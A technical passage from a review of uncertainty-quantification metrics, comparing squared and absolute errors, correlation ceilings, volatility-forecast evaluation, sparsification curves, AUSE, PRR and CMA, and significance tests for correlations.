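To compare the two ceilings at the same variation in uncertainty, we need a distribution for $\sigma$. If $\sigma$ is log-normal, as in Houtekamer's model of ensemble spread, then $c_2 = \sqrt{(1+c^2)^4-1}$, where $c$ is the standard deviation of $\sigma$ divided by its mean. The next table gives the ceilings for Gaussian errors and for Student's t errors with 6 degrees of freedom, scaled to the same standard deviation.

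| $c$ | Gaussian, absolute | Gaussian, squared | Student's t, absolute | Student's t, squared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.13 | 0.14 | 0.11 | 0.09 |
| 0.3 | 0.36 | 0.36 | 0.31 | 0.23 |
| 0.5 | 0.51 | 0.48 | 0.45 | 0.32 |
| 1 | 0.68 | 0.56 | 0.63 | 0.40 |
| no limit | 0.80 | 0.58 | 0.75 | 0.41 |

With Gaussian errors and a $c$ of 0.3 or less, squared and absolute error give nearly the same correlation ceiling. Squaring more than doubles the relative variation in the uncertainties, but it also amplifies the chance factor, and the two effects roughly cancel. The ceilings differ more when the uncertainties vary more. At $c = 0.5$, the ceiling is 0.51 for absolute error and 0.48 for squared error.

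The shape of the error distribution makes a much bigger difference. A Student's t distribution with a kurtosis of 6 lowers the limit for squared errors from 0.58 to 0.41, but the limit for absolute errors only from 0.80 to 0.75. So a study that reports a correlation of 0.35 for squared errors may have a better uncertainty score than one that reports 0.45 for absolute errors. *Assessing the ensemble spread-error relationship* describes this dependence on how spread and error are defined as one of the correlation's basic limitations.

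### What squared errors make possible

People use squared errors despite those lower ceilings mainly because the expected squared error equals the variance whatever the shape of the error distribution. The expected absolute error is a multiple of the standard deviation that depends on the shape: $0.87\sigma$ for uniform errors, $0.80\sigma$ for Gaussian ones and $0.75\sigma$ for the Student's t distribution above. If a chemist finds that absolute errors average 0.75 times the stated standard deviation, the uncertainties could be exactly right if the errors follow that t distribution, or about 6% too large if they are Gaussian. Given enough data, the average squared error would distinguish the two cases without any assumption about the shape.

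This is why weather centres check whether the mean squared error of a forecast equals the mean variance of its ensemble. Dirkson and Buehner (2025), in *Are we misdiagnosing ensemble forecast reliability?*, warn that the centres rely too heavily on this equality. It is necessary for a reliable ensemble but does not guarantee reliability.

The same property helps with confidence curves, which track the average error as the most uncertain cases are removed. Pernot (2022), in *Confidence curves for UQ validation*, simulated reference curves for 1,000 artificial cases using five error distributions, from uniform to a very heavy-tailed Student's t. The curves based on root-mean-square error coincided, but those based on mean absolute error separated, so an analyst using the latter would need to know the error distribution to choose a reference. Dividing each curve by the error of the full test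 set brought them back together, but it also removed the size of the errors, which is needed to check calibration. *Validation of uncertainty quantification metrics* (2023) therefore recommends the root-mean-square version, without this division, for any uncertainty stated as a variance. Heavier tails still widen the band of curves that chance alone could produce, so this version is not completely free of assumptions.

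Squared error also separates random scatter from bias, which is an error in the same direction each time. If every prediction is too high by $b$, the expected squared error is $\sigma^2 + b^2$, so a line fitted to squared errors against variances would still have a slope of 1, with an intercept of $b^2$. Expected absolute error doesn't split into separate terms this way. With bias, it is a curved function of $\sigma$ that again depends on the shape of the distribution.

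The bias would lower the correlation but could not be detected from the correlation alone. With Gaussian errors, log-normal uncertainties and $c = 0.5$, a constant bias as large as the average standard deviation lowers the squared-error correlation from 0.48 to 0.39, even though every $\sigma$ correctly describes the random part of the error.

*Multi-Fidelity Training Reshapes Uncertainty Decomposition in Atomistic Models* uses this kind of algebra to find out why its stated uncertainties are too small on unfamiliar molecules. Each of the ten networks in its ensembles predicts an energy and a variance. In each individual case, the squared error of the ensemble's average prediction equals the average squared error of the members minus the variance among their predictions. For example, if two networks predict 1 and 3 and the true value is 4, their squared errors are 9 and 1, which average 5,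 and the variance between their predictions is 1. Their average prediction is 2, so its squared error is 4, which equals 5 minus 1.

The total uncertainty in that study is the average variance predicted by the networks plus the variance among their predictions. If each network predicted a variance equal to its own squared error, the total would exceed the squared error of the ensemble's prediction by twice the variance among the members. A total that is too small must come from networks that underestimate their own errors. This calculation doesn't work with absolute errors. The squared-error calculation also shows that disagreement among the networks can't reveal a bias they all share.

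### Outliers and heavy tails

When errors are squared, a few cases can determine the result. An error ten times the usual size counts ten times as much in an average of absolute errors and a hundred times as much in an average of squared errors. The Pearson correlation also uses the variance of the squared errors, which contains fourth powers, so the same error counts ten thousand times as much in that variance.

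For some distributions, the variance of the squared error doesn't exist. A Student's t distribution has a finite kurtosis only if it has more than 4 degrees of freedom. With 5 degrees of freedom, the upper limit on the squared-error correlation is 0.33. With 4 or fewer, the correlation measured on a test set approaches zero as the set grows, however good the uncertainties are, because larger and larger outliers inflate the denominator. The upper limit on the absolute-error correlation at 4 degrees of freedom is 0.71.

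Chemical and materials data often come close to this case or go beyond it. Pernot (2024), in *Negative impact of heavy-tailed uncertainty and error distributions*, fitted a distribution to the squared ratios of error to stated uncertainty in the nine test sets tabulated earlier. For four of the nine, the fitted shape corresponded to fewer than 4 degrees of freedom. Pernot also fitted Student's t distributions to the ratios themselves, as mentioned with that table, and five sets were below 4. Only three sets are below 4 in both fits, so the exact number depends on the method, but the problem is clearly common. Of 33 other test sets on materials properties, more than five in six had squared errors with tails heavy enough to make their averages suspect.

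Even the average squared error becomes hard to estimate with such tails. Pernot simulated sets of 5,000 cases with correct uncertainties and computed a 95% bootstrap interval for the average squared ratio of error to uncertainty, which should be 1. With fewer than about 6 degrees of freedom, the intervals began to miss the correct value too often. At 2.1 degrees of freedom, they contained it only about 65% of the time. The expected squared error can be calculated without knowing the shape of the distribution, as described above, but the shape still affects how quickly an average approaches it.

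Chemists who compare the accuracy of models often switch to mean absolute error for this reason. Pernot thinks this switch doesn't work for testing a stated variance, because variance is defined in terms of squared errors. To avoid squares, one would have to state uncertainty differently, for instance as an interval that should contain the outcome 95% of the time. Pernot is right about calibration, but the issue matters much less for correlation. Correlation doesn't depend on scale, so $\sigma$ can be tested against absolute errors without knowing what multiple of $\sigma$ they should average. Pernot recommends the Spearman correlation to reduce the effect of outliers.

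The more recent *Multi-Fidelity Training Reshapes Uncertainty Decomposition in Atomistic Models* has the same difficulty. The researchers excluded 13 to 16 of the 5,000 high-energy test cases in each data split because some of their atoms were closer together than any in the training data. A single such case could dominate both the root-mean-square error of the whole set and an error-removal score computed from absolute errors. Using absolute errors therefore does not fully protect against outliers. The exclusion rule used only the positions of the atoms, so the researchers could not have used it to remove errors that made their uncertainties look bad.

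However, an outlier can be informative. In one of the splits, a single case in another test set accounted for most of the uncertainty about the model's average accuracy, and the total uncertainty score had ranked it as the most uncertain of all 5,000. Squared error gives this success heavy weight, which suits anyone who wants warnings about rare, very large errors.

### Why good volatility forecasts looked useless

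Economists had a long dispute that turned on the low ceiling for squared errors. Volatility is the standard deviation or variance of an asset's return, which is its percentage change in price over a period such as a day. Because quiet and turbulent days tend to come in clusters, volatility is partly predictable. A widely used model called GARCH(1,1) forecasts the variance as

$$\sigma_t^2 = \psi + \alpha\,r_{t-1}^2 + \beta\,\sigma_{t-1}^2$$

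where $r_{t-1}$ is yesterday's return and the constants $\psi$, $\alpha$ and $\beta$ come from past data. Today's return is $r_t = \sigma_t z_t$, with $z_t$ a random factor. This is the same model that Pernot uses for prediction errors, with the return in the place of the error.

Economists tested the forecasts by fitting a line that predicts squared daily returns from the forecast variances. They reported $R^2$, the share of the variation in squared returns that the line accounts for. With a single predictor, $R^2$ is the square of the Pearson correlation. The published values were low, mostly between 0.001 and about 0.1, and some economists concluded that the models had little practical value.

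Andersen and Bollerslev (1998), in *Answering the Skeptics*, showed that a correct model would have produced equally tiny values. They fitted GARCH(1,1) to five years of daily exchange rates of the German mark and the Japanese yen against the US dollar, then tested it on the following 260 weekdays. The $R^2$ was 0.047 for the mark and about 0.025 for the yen, equivalent to correlations of 0.22 and 0.16. But if GARCH(1,1) is exactly right, the expected value is

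$$R^2 = \frac{\alpha^2}{1-\beta^2-2\alpha\beta}$$

With the fitted constants for the mark, $\alpha = 0.068$ and $\beta = 0.898$, this gives 0.064, and for the yen it gives 0.096. They also showed that $R^2$ cannot exceed $1/k$, which is one third for Gaussian returns. This bound is the square of the limit $1/\sqrt{k}$ derived above.

A low ceiling shows only that the poor results don't count against the model. To show that the forecasts were good, Andersen and Bollerslev needed a less noisy measure of each day's volatility. They divided the day into 288 five-minute periods and added up the squared returns. The expected total is still the day's variance, but adding up many of them averages out most of the chance factor. The table below gives the $R^2$ for the same daily forecasts against increasingly precise measures of volatility. The expected values come from simulations in which volatility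 moves continuously and follows the fitted model.

| Returns squared and added up | Mark, observed | Mark, expected | Yen, observed | Yen, expected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One daily return | 0.047 | 0.063 | 0.025 | 0.089 |
| Eight-hour returns | 0.133 | 0.151 | 0.095 | 0.198 |
| Hourly returns | 0.331 | 0.383 | 0.237 | 0.419 |
| Five-minute returns | 0.479 | 0.483 | 0.392 | 0.488 |

The forecasts are identical in every row, so the correlation for the mark rises from 0.22 to 0.69 only because the outcome is measured better. In the simulations, the noise in a squared daily return had almost seven times the variance of the volatility it was used to measure. Even a perfect measurement would have raised $R^2$ only to 0.495, because volatility also changes during the day in ways that can't be predicted the day before.

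The case is weaker for the yen, where the observed values are below the expected ones in every row. This is partly because squares are sensitive to outliers. Leaving out the two most volatile days of the year raises the last observed value from 0.392 to 0.456.

Using absolute returns would probably not have avoided the dispute. In the abstract of the working-paper version, *Answering the Critics*, Andersen and Bollerslev mention both squared and absolute returns as standards by which the models seemed poor. For a series like the mark, where the forecast standard deviation varies by only about 20% of its mean, the ceilings for squared and absolute returns both correspond to an $R^2$ of about 0.06. Andersen and Bollerslev preferred squared returns because the fitted line should then have an intercept of 0 and a slope of 1 if the model is correct. With absolute returns, the correct slope depends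 on the distribution.

Most other fields can't use the five-minute solution. A chemist, for example, has only one error per molecule and can't divide it into 288 smaller ones, so must either average over similar cases or accept the low correlation.

### Which comparisons survive a noisy target

Even if the correlations are low, an analyst may only want to know which of two forecasts is better. In *Volatility Forecast Comparison Using Imperfect Volatility Proxies*, Patton (2004) asks when a noisy stand-in for volatility, such as the squared return, ranks forecasts the same way the true variance would. The comparisons use loss functions, which penalize each forecast according to the outcome. The forecast with the lowest average penalty ranks first.

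Some economists had moved from squared to absolute or square-root penalties so that a few extreme days wouldn't decide the result. Patton shows that this can make a wrong forecast score better than the correct one. For example, suppose returns are Gaussian with a true variance of 1, and the penalty is $(|r|-\sqrt{h})^2$, where $r$ is the return and $h$ is the forecast variance. The correct forecast, $h = 1$, has an average penalty of 0.40, but a forecast of $h = 0.64$, 36% too low, has an average penalty of only 0.36. The average penalty is smallest when $\sqrt{h}$ equals the average absolute return, which is 0.80 standard deviations, and $0.80^2 = 0.64$. With heavier tails, the forecast that minimizes the penalty is even lower.

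Patton examined nine penalties from the literature. With Gaussian returns, the forecast with the lowest average penalty ranged from about a quarter of the true variance to three times the true variance, depending on the penalty, which helps explain why earlier studies had disagreed about the best model. That forecast is always the true variance for only two of the nine: the squared difference between $r^2$ and $h$, and QLIKE, $\log h + r^2/h$. More precise measurements of the variance reduce the distortion. With the square-root penalty above, the best-scoring forecast rises from 0.64 of the true variance to 0.96 with half-hourly returns and 0.99 with five-minute returns.

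The two reliable penalties can still rank two forecasts differently when neither forecast is correct. Patton compared two simple forecasts of the volatility of IBM shares over 2,500 days. One was the average squared return over the past 60 days, and the other gave more weight to recent days. QLIKE ranked the second forecast higher, and the difference was significant when Patton measured volatility from returns within the day. The squared difference ranked the first higher, though not significantly.

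A correlation is safer than most of these penalties. Patton cites a result by Meddahi that noise in the stand-in doesn't affect the ranking of forecasts by the $R^2$ of the fitted line. As long as the squared return is right on average, it has the same covariance with any forecast as the true variance does. The noise only increases the standard deviation in the correlation's denominator, and it does so by the same factor for every forecast. So all the correlations shrink proportionally and their order stays the same, apart from sampling error.

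For absolute errors, the argument also assumes that the expected absolute error is the same multiple of $\sigma$ in every case, whether that multiple is 0.80 or 0.75. The downward bias that Patton found then doesn't affect the correlation, because it only multiplies the score by a constant. But if some molecules have Gaussian errors and others have heavy-tailed ones, the multiple differs between them, and a score that partly reflects the shape of the distribution can correlate better with absolute error than the exact standard deviation does. Taking logarithms, as Van Schaeybroeck does, involves a similar assumption. Patton notes that the $R^2$ of a line fitted to logarithms does not always preserve the ranking.

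### Choosing between them

An analyst who needs only the order of the errors can use a rank correlation, which is the same for squared and absolute errors. For a Pearson correlation, pairing variances with squared errors is better if the score is meant to be a variance and the analyst also wants to check its size or look for bias. This pairing is also better for comparing several variance forecasts on the same cases when the shape of the error distribution may differ from case to case.

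Before relying on squared errors, the analyst should recompute the correlation without the one or two largest errors, and fit a Student's t distribution to the errors divided by their uncertainties. If the correlation changes a lot, or the fit gives fewer than about 6 degrees of freedom, it is safer to correlate standard deviations with absolute errors. A user who is mainly concerned about rare, very large errors still has reason to use squared errors, but should report how many cases the result depends on.

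The correlation needs to be compared with the ceiling for the kind of error used, squared or absolute. With the Student's t errors in the table above and $c = 1$, a correlation of 0.40 equals the ceiling for squared errors but is less than two thirds of the ceiling for absolute errors.

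## Rank correlation or error-removal curves

Someone who plans to discard or recheck the least certain predictions wants to know how large the errors are among the rest, which a correlation doesn't show. A sparsification curve, which chemists usually call a confidence curve, does. The analyst removes the prediction with the highest uncertainty score, computes the average error of the others, removes the next most uncertain prediction, and so on. For the five predictions from earlier, the order of removal is E, D, C, B:

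| Predictions removed | Most uncertain first | Largest error first | Random order | Expected if the standard deviations are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.50 | 2.50 | 2.50 | 2.39 |
| 1 | 1.63 | 1.63 | 2.50 | 1.99 |
| 2 | 1.50 | 1.17 | 2.50 | 1.60 |
| 3 | 1.75 | 0.75 | 2.50 | 1.20 |
| 4 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 2.50 | 0.80 |

Removing E, which has the largest error, lowers the average sharply. Removing C raises the average from 1.50 to 1.75, because C has a small error and B, which has a large one, remains.

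Removing the cases with the largest errors first gives the oracle curve, so called because only someone who already knew every error could follow that order. AUSE is the area between the sparsification curve and the oracle, and lower values are better. Here the two curves differ by 0.33 after two removals and by 1.00 after three. Each removal takes out a fifth of the cases, so AUSE is 0.2 × 1.33, or 0.27. Many researchers divide this by the average error of the full set, which gives 0.11.

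The prediction rejection ratio (PRR) instead measures how much of the gap between random removal and the oracle the score closes. With $A$ for the area under each curve,

$$\text{PRR} = \frac{A_{\text{random}} - A_{\text{uncertainty}}}{A_{\text{random}} - A_{\text{oracle}}}$$

The oracle gets 1 and random removal gets 0 on average. The example gets 0.73, close to its Spearman correlation of 0.70.

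The two can also disagree badly. If B's error were 30 instead of 3, the Spearman correlation would still be 0.40, because it uses only ranks and B's error is the largest of the five either way. But PRR would fall to −0.29, worse than random removal. B has the second-lowest uncertainty, so it would remain in the set through the first three removals, and the average error would rise with each one.

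### Replacing the oracle

An uncertainty score cannot match the oracle or reach a correlation of 1, because it cannot predict the part of each error that is pure chance. Pernot points out that the oracle would fit the stated uncertainties only if every error were exactly as large as its standard deviation.

Pernot therefore replaces the oracle with a probabilistic reference curve. It is built like the simulated reference, but the analyst computes a sparsification curve instead of a correlation for each set of artificial errors. The average of these curves is the reference, and their scatter gives a band that should contain the real curve if the uncertainties are right. The last column of the table gives this reference for Gaussian errors, whose expected average is 0.80 times the average standard deviation of the remaining cases. After three removals, the example's curve is 1.00 above the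 oracle but only 0.55 above the reference, a difference that chance could easily produce with two cases left. In Pernot's example with 1,000 cases, the band widens notably towards the end of the curve, where only ten cases remain after 99% are removed.

The reference also depends on the size of the uncertainties, unlike the oracle. Pernot examined a random forest (a model that averages many decision trees) whose stated uncertainties for diffusion data were about 1.4 times too large. The total distance between its curve and the reference was 9.5, well above the limit of 1.1 that correct uncertainties would exceed only 5% of the time. Dividing every uncertainty by 1.4 reduced the distance to 0.77, just below the new limit of 0.83. The division changed the reference but not the order of removal, so the sparsification curve and its AUSE stayed the same.

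The analyst does not always need a reference. If the score only has to identify predictions at risk of large errors, for example to decide which molecules to measure next, Pernot considers a continuously falling curve sufficient.

### Does AUSE reward accuracy?

Computer vision researchers have disagreed about whether to report AUSE or Spearman. Xiang, Barnes and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring and Modeling Uncertainty Degree for Monocular Depth Estimation*, studied models that estimate the distance to every pixel from a single photograph. They prefer Spearman because a model can lower its AUSE just by making smaller errors. Halving every error halves both the sparsification curve and the oracle curve, and so halves the area between them, without changing the order of the errors.

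They support this with results for indoor scenes (the NYU dataset) and driving scenes (KITTI). The table compares their DenseNet-based model with an earlier method, LDU. Errors are root-mean-square. The next-to-last column, which is not in their paper, is AUSE divided by the error.

| Dataset and method | Error | AUSE | AUSE divided by error | Spearman |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NYU, LDU | 0.40 | 0.126 | 0.31 | 0.312 |
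| NYU, Xiang and colleagues | 0.48 | 0.153 | 0.32 | 0.310 |
| KITTI, LDU | 3.08 | 0.326 | 0.11 | 0.670 |
| KITTI, Xiang and colleagues | 2.55 | 0.235 | 0.09 | 0.678 |

The two methods have nearly equal Spearman correlations on each dataset, but the more accurate one always has a clearly lower AUSE. The two metrics disagree more between datasets. The Spearman correlation is more than twice as high on KITTI, but AUSE is also higher there, which would mean that the uncertainties are less useful.

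Dividing AUSE removes most of the conflict. The two methods are then almost tied on NYU, and both do far better on KITTI, in agreement with Spearman. All eleven models that Xiang and colleagues tested on both datasets also have a lower divided AUSE on KITTI. Their objection therefore holds for AUSE in the units of the error, but is much weaker against the divided version.

Division doesn't make AUSE comparable across all test sets, because the oracle still depends on the shape of the error distribution. With Gaussian errors and absolute error as the measure, the divided AUSE is about 0.57 if every prediction has the same true standard deviation, because no score can then order the errors. If the standard deviations vary, a perfectly correct score gives a lower AUSE, but never 0. AUSE therefore has a best attainable value, as correlation does, and this value changes from one test set to another.

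### The claim that Spearman converges to zero

*Uncertainty Quantification Metrics for Deep Regression*, the 2024 study by Kristoffersson Lind, Xiong and colleagues, gives the opposite advice. It discourages using Spearman correlation to evaluate uncertainties and recommends AUSE instead, mainly because Spearman was unstable on small test sets and went to zero as the test sets grew. If Spearman behaved this way in general, much of the evidence on uncertainty scores would be invalid.

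The claim rests largely on artificial data whose noise has a standard deviation proportional to $|\cos x|$, where $x$ is the input. Because the noise is known, the perfectly correct uncertainty score is also known. The study reports a Spearman correlation of 0.028 for this score on 1,000 points.

That value can't be right. Applying the arctangent formula for pairs of predictions to all pairs of standard deviations gives an expected correlation of about 0.53. With 1,000 points, chance typically moves the result by only about 0.03.

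The study's own AUSE values also contradict the zero Spearman correlation. They fall from 0.59 on data with constant noise to 0.23 on data with varying noise. For Gaussian errors, the divided AUSE should be about 0.57 when the order is uninformative and about 0.21 when the correct standard deviations follow $|\cos x|$. Both reported values are close to these, so the uncertainties evidently ordered the errors about as well as correct ones should. Spearman correlation depends on the same order, so it could not have been near zero.

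The study's explanation is that many points near $x = 0$ have similar uncertainties but very different errors, and that this matters less when points are sparse. Such points do lower the correlation, but drawing more points from the same distribution adds similar and dissimilar pairs in the same proportions, so the correlation settles at its expected value.

A computing mistake is the most likely cause. Two unrelated lists of eight numbers typically have a correlation of about 0.4 in either direction, and two unrelated lists of 1,000 have about 0.03. If the scores and errors had accidentally been put in different orders, the correlations would therefore be large in small samples and shrink towards zero in larger ones. Using signed errors instead of absolute errors would have a similar effect, because positive and negative errors cancel out.

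The same problem seems to affect the study's test on real stereo images. The Spearman correlations there are between 0.0006 and 0.0040, while AUSE improves from 0.16 to 0.10 as the researchers add noise to the images. Xiang and colleagues computed Spearman within single images of up to about 300,000 pixels and obtained averages from 0.19 to 0.34 on NYU and from 0.54 to 0.70 on KITTI, so dense images don't necessarily produce correlations near zero.

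The 2025 conference poster for *Uncertainty Quantification Metrics for Deep Regression* repeated the uncorrected claim that Spearman converges to zero and should not be used with dense samples.

Some of the study's other advice still holds. It found that calibration error, which compares stated probabilities with how often outcomes occur, stabilized with fewer test cases than AUSE. It also shows that a bad model can score well on ranking. On data where the outcome could fall near either of two separate values, an ensemble predicted the average of the two, yet its AUSE was nearly perfect. The same objection would apply to a Spearman correlation.

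Two of the study's findings count against AUSE. On inputs outside the training range, AUSE was 0.60 for one model and 1.39 for another, although their predicted distributions looked much alike. According to the study, AUSE also shows only which of two models is better, not how good either one is. Without the zero result, the study gives little reason to replace Spearman correlation with AUSE.

### Joining AUROC, Spearman and PRR

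AUROC requires right/wrong labels and Spearman correlation is meant for numerical errors, so their results are hard to compare. *Assessing Monotone Dependence* (Walz, Eberl and Gneiting, 2026) connects them with a coefficient of monotone association (CMA). CMA equals AUROC when the outcome has only two values, and $(\rho+1)/2$ when the scores and outcomes are both continuous, where $\rho$ is the Spearman correlation.

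Walz and colleagues also prove that, for continuous errors, CMA is an average of the AUROCs at every possible threshold between right and wrong:

$$\text{CMA} = 6\int_0^1 \alpha(1-\alpha)\,\text{AUROC}_\alpha\,d\alpha$$

Here $\text{AUROC}_\alpha$ is the value obtained when the smallest share $\alpha$ of the errors counts as right. The five-prediction example has four possible thresholds, and the version of the formula for finite samples gives them weights of 0.2, 0.3, 0.3 and 0.2:

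| Predictions counted as right | AUROC | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1.00 | 0.2 |
| A, C | 0.83 | 0.3 |
| A, C, D | 0.67 | 0.3 |
| A, C, D, B | 1.00 | 0.2 |

The weighted average is 0.85, which is exactly $(0.70+1)/2$. The Spearman correlation therefore summarizes the AUROCs at all thresholds, so the analyst doesn't have to pick one arbitrarily.

The weights favour thresholds near the median error. Thresholds that label at most 5% of cases as wrong have a combined weight of only 0.7%. A score could completely fail to detect the worst 1% of errors with little effect on its Spearman correlation, so an analyst who cares about those errors should compute AUROC at the 1% threshold.

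CMA also handles outcomes with many ties better than Spearman correlation does. If half the answers are right and half are wrong, a continuous score that separates them perfectly has a Spearman correlation of only 0.87, because the score lacks the ties in the outcomes, while its CMA is 1. Grades for language-model answers often take only a few distinct values, and Walz and colleagues applied CMA to 180 combinations of models, question sets, uncertainty scores and grading methods without converting the grades to right/wrong labels.

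For right/wrong labels, PRR adds very little to AUROC. *Evaluating LLM Uncertainty in Long-Form Generation Using Deterministic Ground Truth* (Amit, Galil and El-Yaniv, 2026) tested more than 50 language models on generated tasks in areas such as mathematics, logic and code, each with a single correct long answer. AUROC and PRR ranked the results almost identically across the pooled parts of all the answers, and their agreement was still high within single answers. The paper also cites rank correlations of 0.90, 0.96 and 0.98 between the two measures on three question sets from one other team, and an average of 0.96 on four sets from another.

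Some researchers compute PRR by dividing the remaining errors by the size of the full test set, as if an expert had answered the removed questions perfectly. With right/wrong labels, this version equals $2 \times \text{AUROC} - 1$ exactly. If errors above 2.5 count as wrong in the five-prediction example, AUROC is 2/3 and this PRR is 1/3. The version defined earlier averages over the remaining cases only, which gives extra weight to the end of the curve. It still agrees closely with AUROC, though not exactly, so reporting both PRR and AUROC on the same labels is mostly repetition.

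PRR does add information when errors are numerical, because it accounts for the size of each error, as the case with B's error of 30 showed.

### A measure that uses the sizes of the scores

Spearman, AUSE and PRR all ignore how far apart the scores are. Moukari, Simon and colleagues (2019), in *n-MeRCI*, saw this as a limitation of sparsification curves. Their measure multiplies all the uncertainties by one common factor $\lambda$, chosen so that the rescaled uncertainties are at least as large as the errors in a fixed share of cases, usually 95%. It then asks how large they had to become on average:

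$$\text{n-MeRCI} = \frac{\lambda\bar\sigma - \text{MAE}}{e_{95} - \text{MAE}}$$

Here $\bar\sigma$ is the average stated uncertainty, MAE is the mean absolute error, and $e_{95}$ is the 95th percentile of the absolute errors. The result is 0 if every uncertainty is proportional to its error and 1 if all the uncertainties are equal. A result above 1 is worse than a constant uncertainty would give.

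With only five predictions, the simplest choice is to cover all of them. B has the largest ratio of error to uncertainty, 3/2, so $\lambda = 1.5$ and the average rescaled uncertainty is 4.5. The largest error is 6, so n-MeRCI is $(4.5-2.5)/(6-2.5) = 0.57$. If the method had output variances instead of standard deviations, the order would be the same but n-MeRCI would be 1.64. The measure can therefore detect uncertainties that are too far apart or too close together, but it can't detect when every uncertainty is too large by the same factor.

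One drawback is that its factor $\lambda$ depends on a single case near the chosen percentile. The 95% setting gives some protection against outliers, but Moukari and colleagues advise choosing the percentile according to how many outliers the data are thought to contain, which the analyst may not know. Another drawback is that 0 is again the score of an unreachable oracle. On the data with noise proportional to $|\cos x|$, the exactly correct standard deviations would score about 0.74, which looks closer to useless than to perfect. A simulated reference would correct this impression, as it does for the other measures.

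### Which measure to report

Spearman correlation is the better default for numerical errors when the models differ in accuracy or the scores have different units. It has a fixed range, and a simulated reference shows the highest value it could have reached. AUROC is the natural choice for right/wrong labels, and CMA for grades with many ties.

A sparsification curve is more useful when someone will remove or recheck cases. A laboratory that can repeat only 10% of its measurements should look at the curve at 10% rather than AUSE, which also counts the results of repeating 90%. For uncertainties stated as standard deviations, the curve should use root-mean-square error and come with Pernot's reference and band.

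AUSE works best for comparing several uncertainty scores for the same predictions. The scores share one oracle, so any difference in AUSE comes from the order in which they remove cases. When comparing models with different errors, AUSE should at least be divided by the total error, and even then a small difference may reflect the shape of the error distribution.

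## Sample size and what a significance test shows

Another test set of the same size would give a somewhat different correlation, AUROC or AUSE. Adding cases narrows the range of likely results but doesn't push a Spearman correlation towards zero, contrary to the claim discussed earlier.

Researchers often report a p-value alongside the correlation. A low p-value is evidence that the correlation is above zero. It is not evidence that the score is close to the best possible or that the method beats its rivals, though readers tend to take it that way.

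### Testing against zero

The p-value is the probability of a correlation at least this far from zero if scores and errors were unrelated. The standard test takes the correlation $r$ and the number of cases $n$, computes

$$t = r\sqrt{\frac{n-2}{1-r^2}}$$

and compares the result with a Student's t distribution with $n-2$ degrees of freedom. A correlation of 0.30 from 30 cases gives $t = 1.66$ and a p-value of 0.11.

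An interval is more informative. Fisher's method first converts the correlation to

$$z = \tfrac{1}{2}\ln\frac{1+r}{1-r}$$

because the standard error of $z$ is about $1/\sqrt{n-3}$ whatever the true correlation. Here $z$ is 0.31 and its standard error is 0.19. Going 1.96 standard errors in each direction gives −0.07 and 0.69, which convert back to correlations of −0.07 and 0.60. So 30 cases can't distinguish a worthless score from a very good one.

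| Correlation | Cases | 95% interval | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | 30 | −0.07 to 0.60 | 0.11 |
| 0.30 | 85 | 0.09 to 0.48 | 0.005 |
| 0.30 | 1,000 | 0.24 to 0.36 | below 10⁻²⁰ |
| 0.05 | 5,000 | 0.02 to 0.08 | 0.0004 |

The Spearman correlation of 0.05 in the last row is highly significant, but an uncertainty score with that correlation orders only about 52% of pairs correctly, compared with 50% by chance, so few users could make use of it.

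The same formula gives the number of cases a study needs. If the true correlation is 0.30, about 85 cases give 80% power, meaning that 80% of such test sets would produce a p-value below 0.05. Distinguishing a correlation of 0.50 from one of 0.30 on separate test sets takes about 280 cases per method, and distinguishing 0.35 from 0.30 takes about 5,000.

Fisher's formula assumes that both quantities are normally distributed, but absolute errors are not. This matters little for rank correlations. For set 3 in Pernot's table, which has 2,040 cases and a correlation of 0.26, the formula and Pernot's bootstrap both give an interval of 0.22 to 0.30. The assumption matters more for Pearson correlations, so a bootstrap is safer for them. With normally distributed errors and log-normal uncertainties whose standard deviation is half their mean, the true standard error in large samples is about 1.5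 times the one from Fisher's formula.

A permutation test avoids the assumption when the question is only whether any relation exists. The analyst shuffles the errors among the cases many times and counts how often the shuffled correlation is at least as high as the observed one. The errors of the five predictions from earlier have 120 possible orders, and 14 of them give a Spearman correlation of 0.70 or more, so the one-sided p-value is 14/120, or 0.12. With five cases, only a correlation of 0.90 or 1 would reach significance.

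The precision of an AUROC estimate depends mostly on the number of cases with the rarer label. If 20 of 1,000 answers are wrong, an uninformative score can easily get an AUROC from 0.37 to 0.63 by chance. About 80 answers split evenly between right and wrong would give an equally precise estimate.

### Testing against the ceiling

Set 7 in Pernot's table has 13,885 molecules and a correlation of 0.31, about 38 standard errors above zero, so the uncertainties are clearly related to the errors. But the correlation's bootstrap interval lies entirely below both the Gaussian and the Student's t reference, which means the relationship is weaker than it would be if the uncertainties matched the errors.

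Pernot measures the gap between an observed correlation and a reference value by subtracting the reference from the observed correlation, then dividing by the distance from the observed correlation to the end of its interval on the reference's side. A result below −1 or above 1 means that the reference lies outside the interval. For set 7, the result is about −3 with the Gaussian reference and −2 with the other reference. For set 3, it is about 0.25 with the Gaussian reference.

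Rasmussen and colleagues reversed the comparison: they treated the observed correlation as fixed and compared it with the spread of the simulated correlations. Pernot objects that this ignores the sampling error in the observed correlation, and that the limits of the simulated range can depend heavily on the assumed error distribution.

A correlation measured on a small test set will usually be consistent with its reference value because its confidence interval is wide. The interval from 30 cases above contains a ceiling of 0.50, but it also contains zero. By Fisher's formula, it takes about 140 cases to have 80% power to show that a true correlation of 0.30 is below 0.50.

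### Comparing two methods

Suppose two methods have correlations of 0.22 and 0.18 on the same 100 cases, with p-values of 0.03 and 0.07. These results don't show that only the first method works, because each test compares one correlation with zero and gives almost no information about the difference of 0.04 between them.

A paired bootstrap directly tests the difference between two correlations. The analyst draws cases at random with replacement, computes both correlations on the same draw, and records the difference. After 1,000 or more draws, the middle 95% of the differences form a 95% confidence interval. Agnimo, Korba and colleagues (2026) compute intervals for AUROC differences this way in *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?*

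When two scores are compared against the same errors, there are also formulas for dependent correlations. The Meng–Rosenthal–Rubin test uses

$$Z = (z_A - z_B)\sqrt{\frac{n-3}{2(1-r_{AB})h}}, \qquad h = \frac{1-f\,\overline{r^2}}{1-\overline{r^2}}, \qquad f = \frac{1-r_{AB}}{2(1-\overline{r^2})}$$

Here $z_A$ and $z_B$ are the two correlations with error after Fisher's transformation, $r_{AB}$ is the correlation between the two scores, and $\overline{r^2}$ is the average of the two squared correlations with error. The formula caps $f$ at 1. A $Z$ above 1.96 or below −1.96 is significant at the 5% level.

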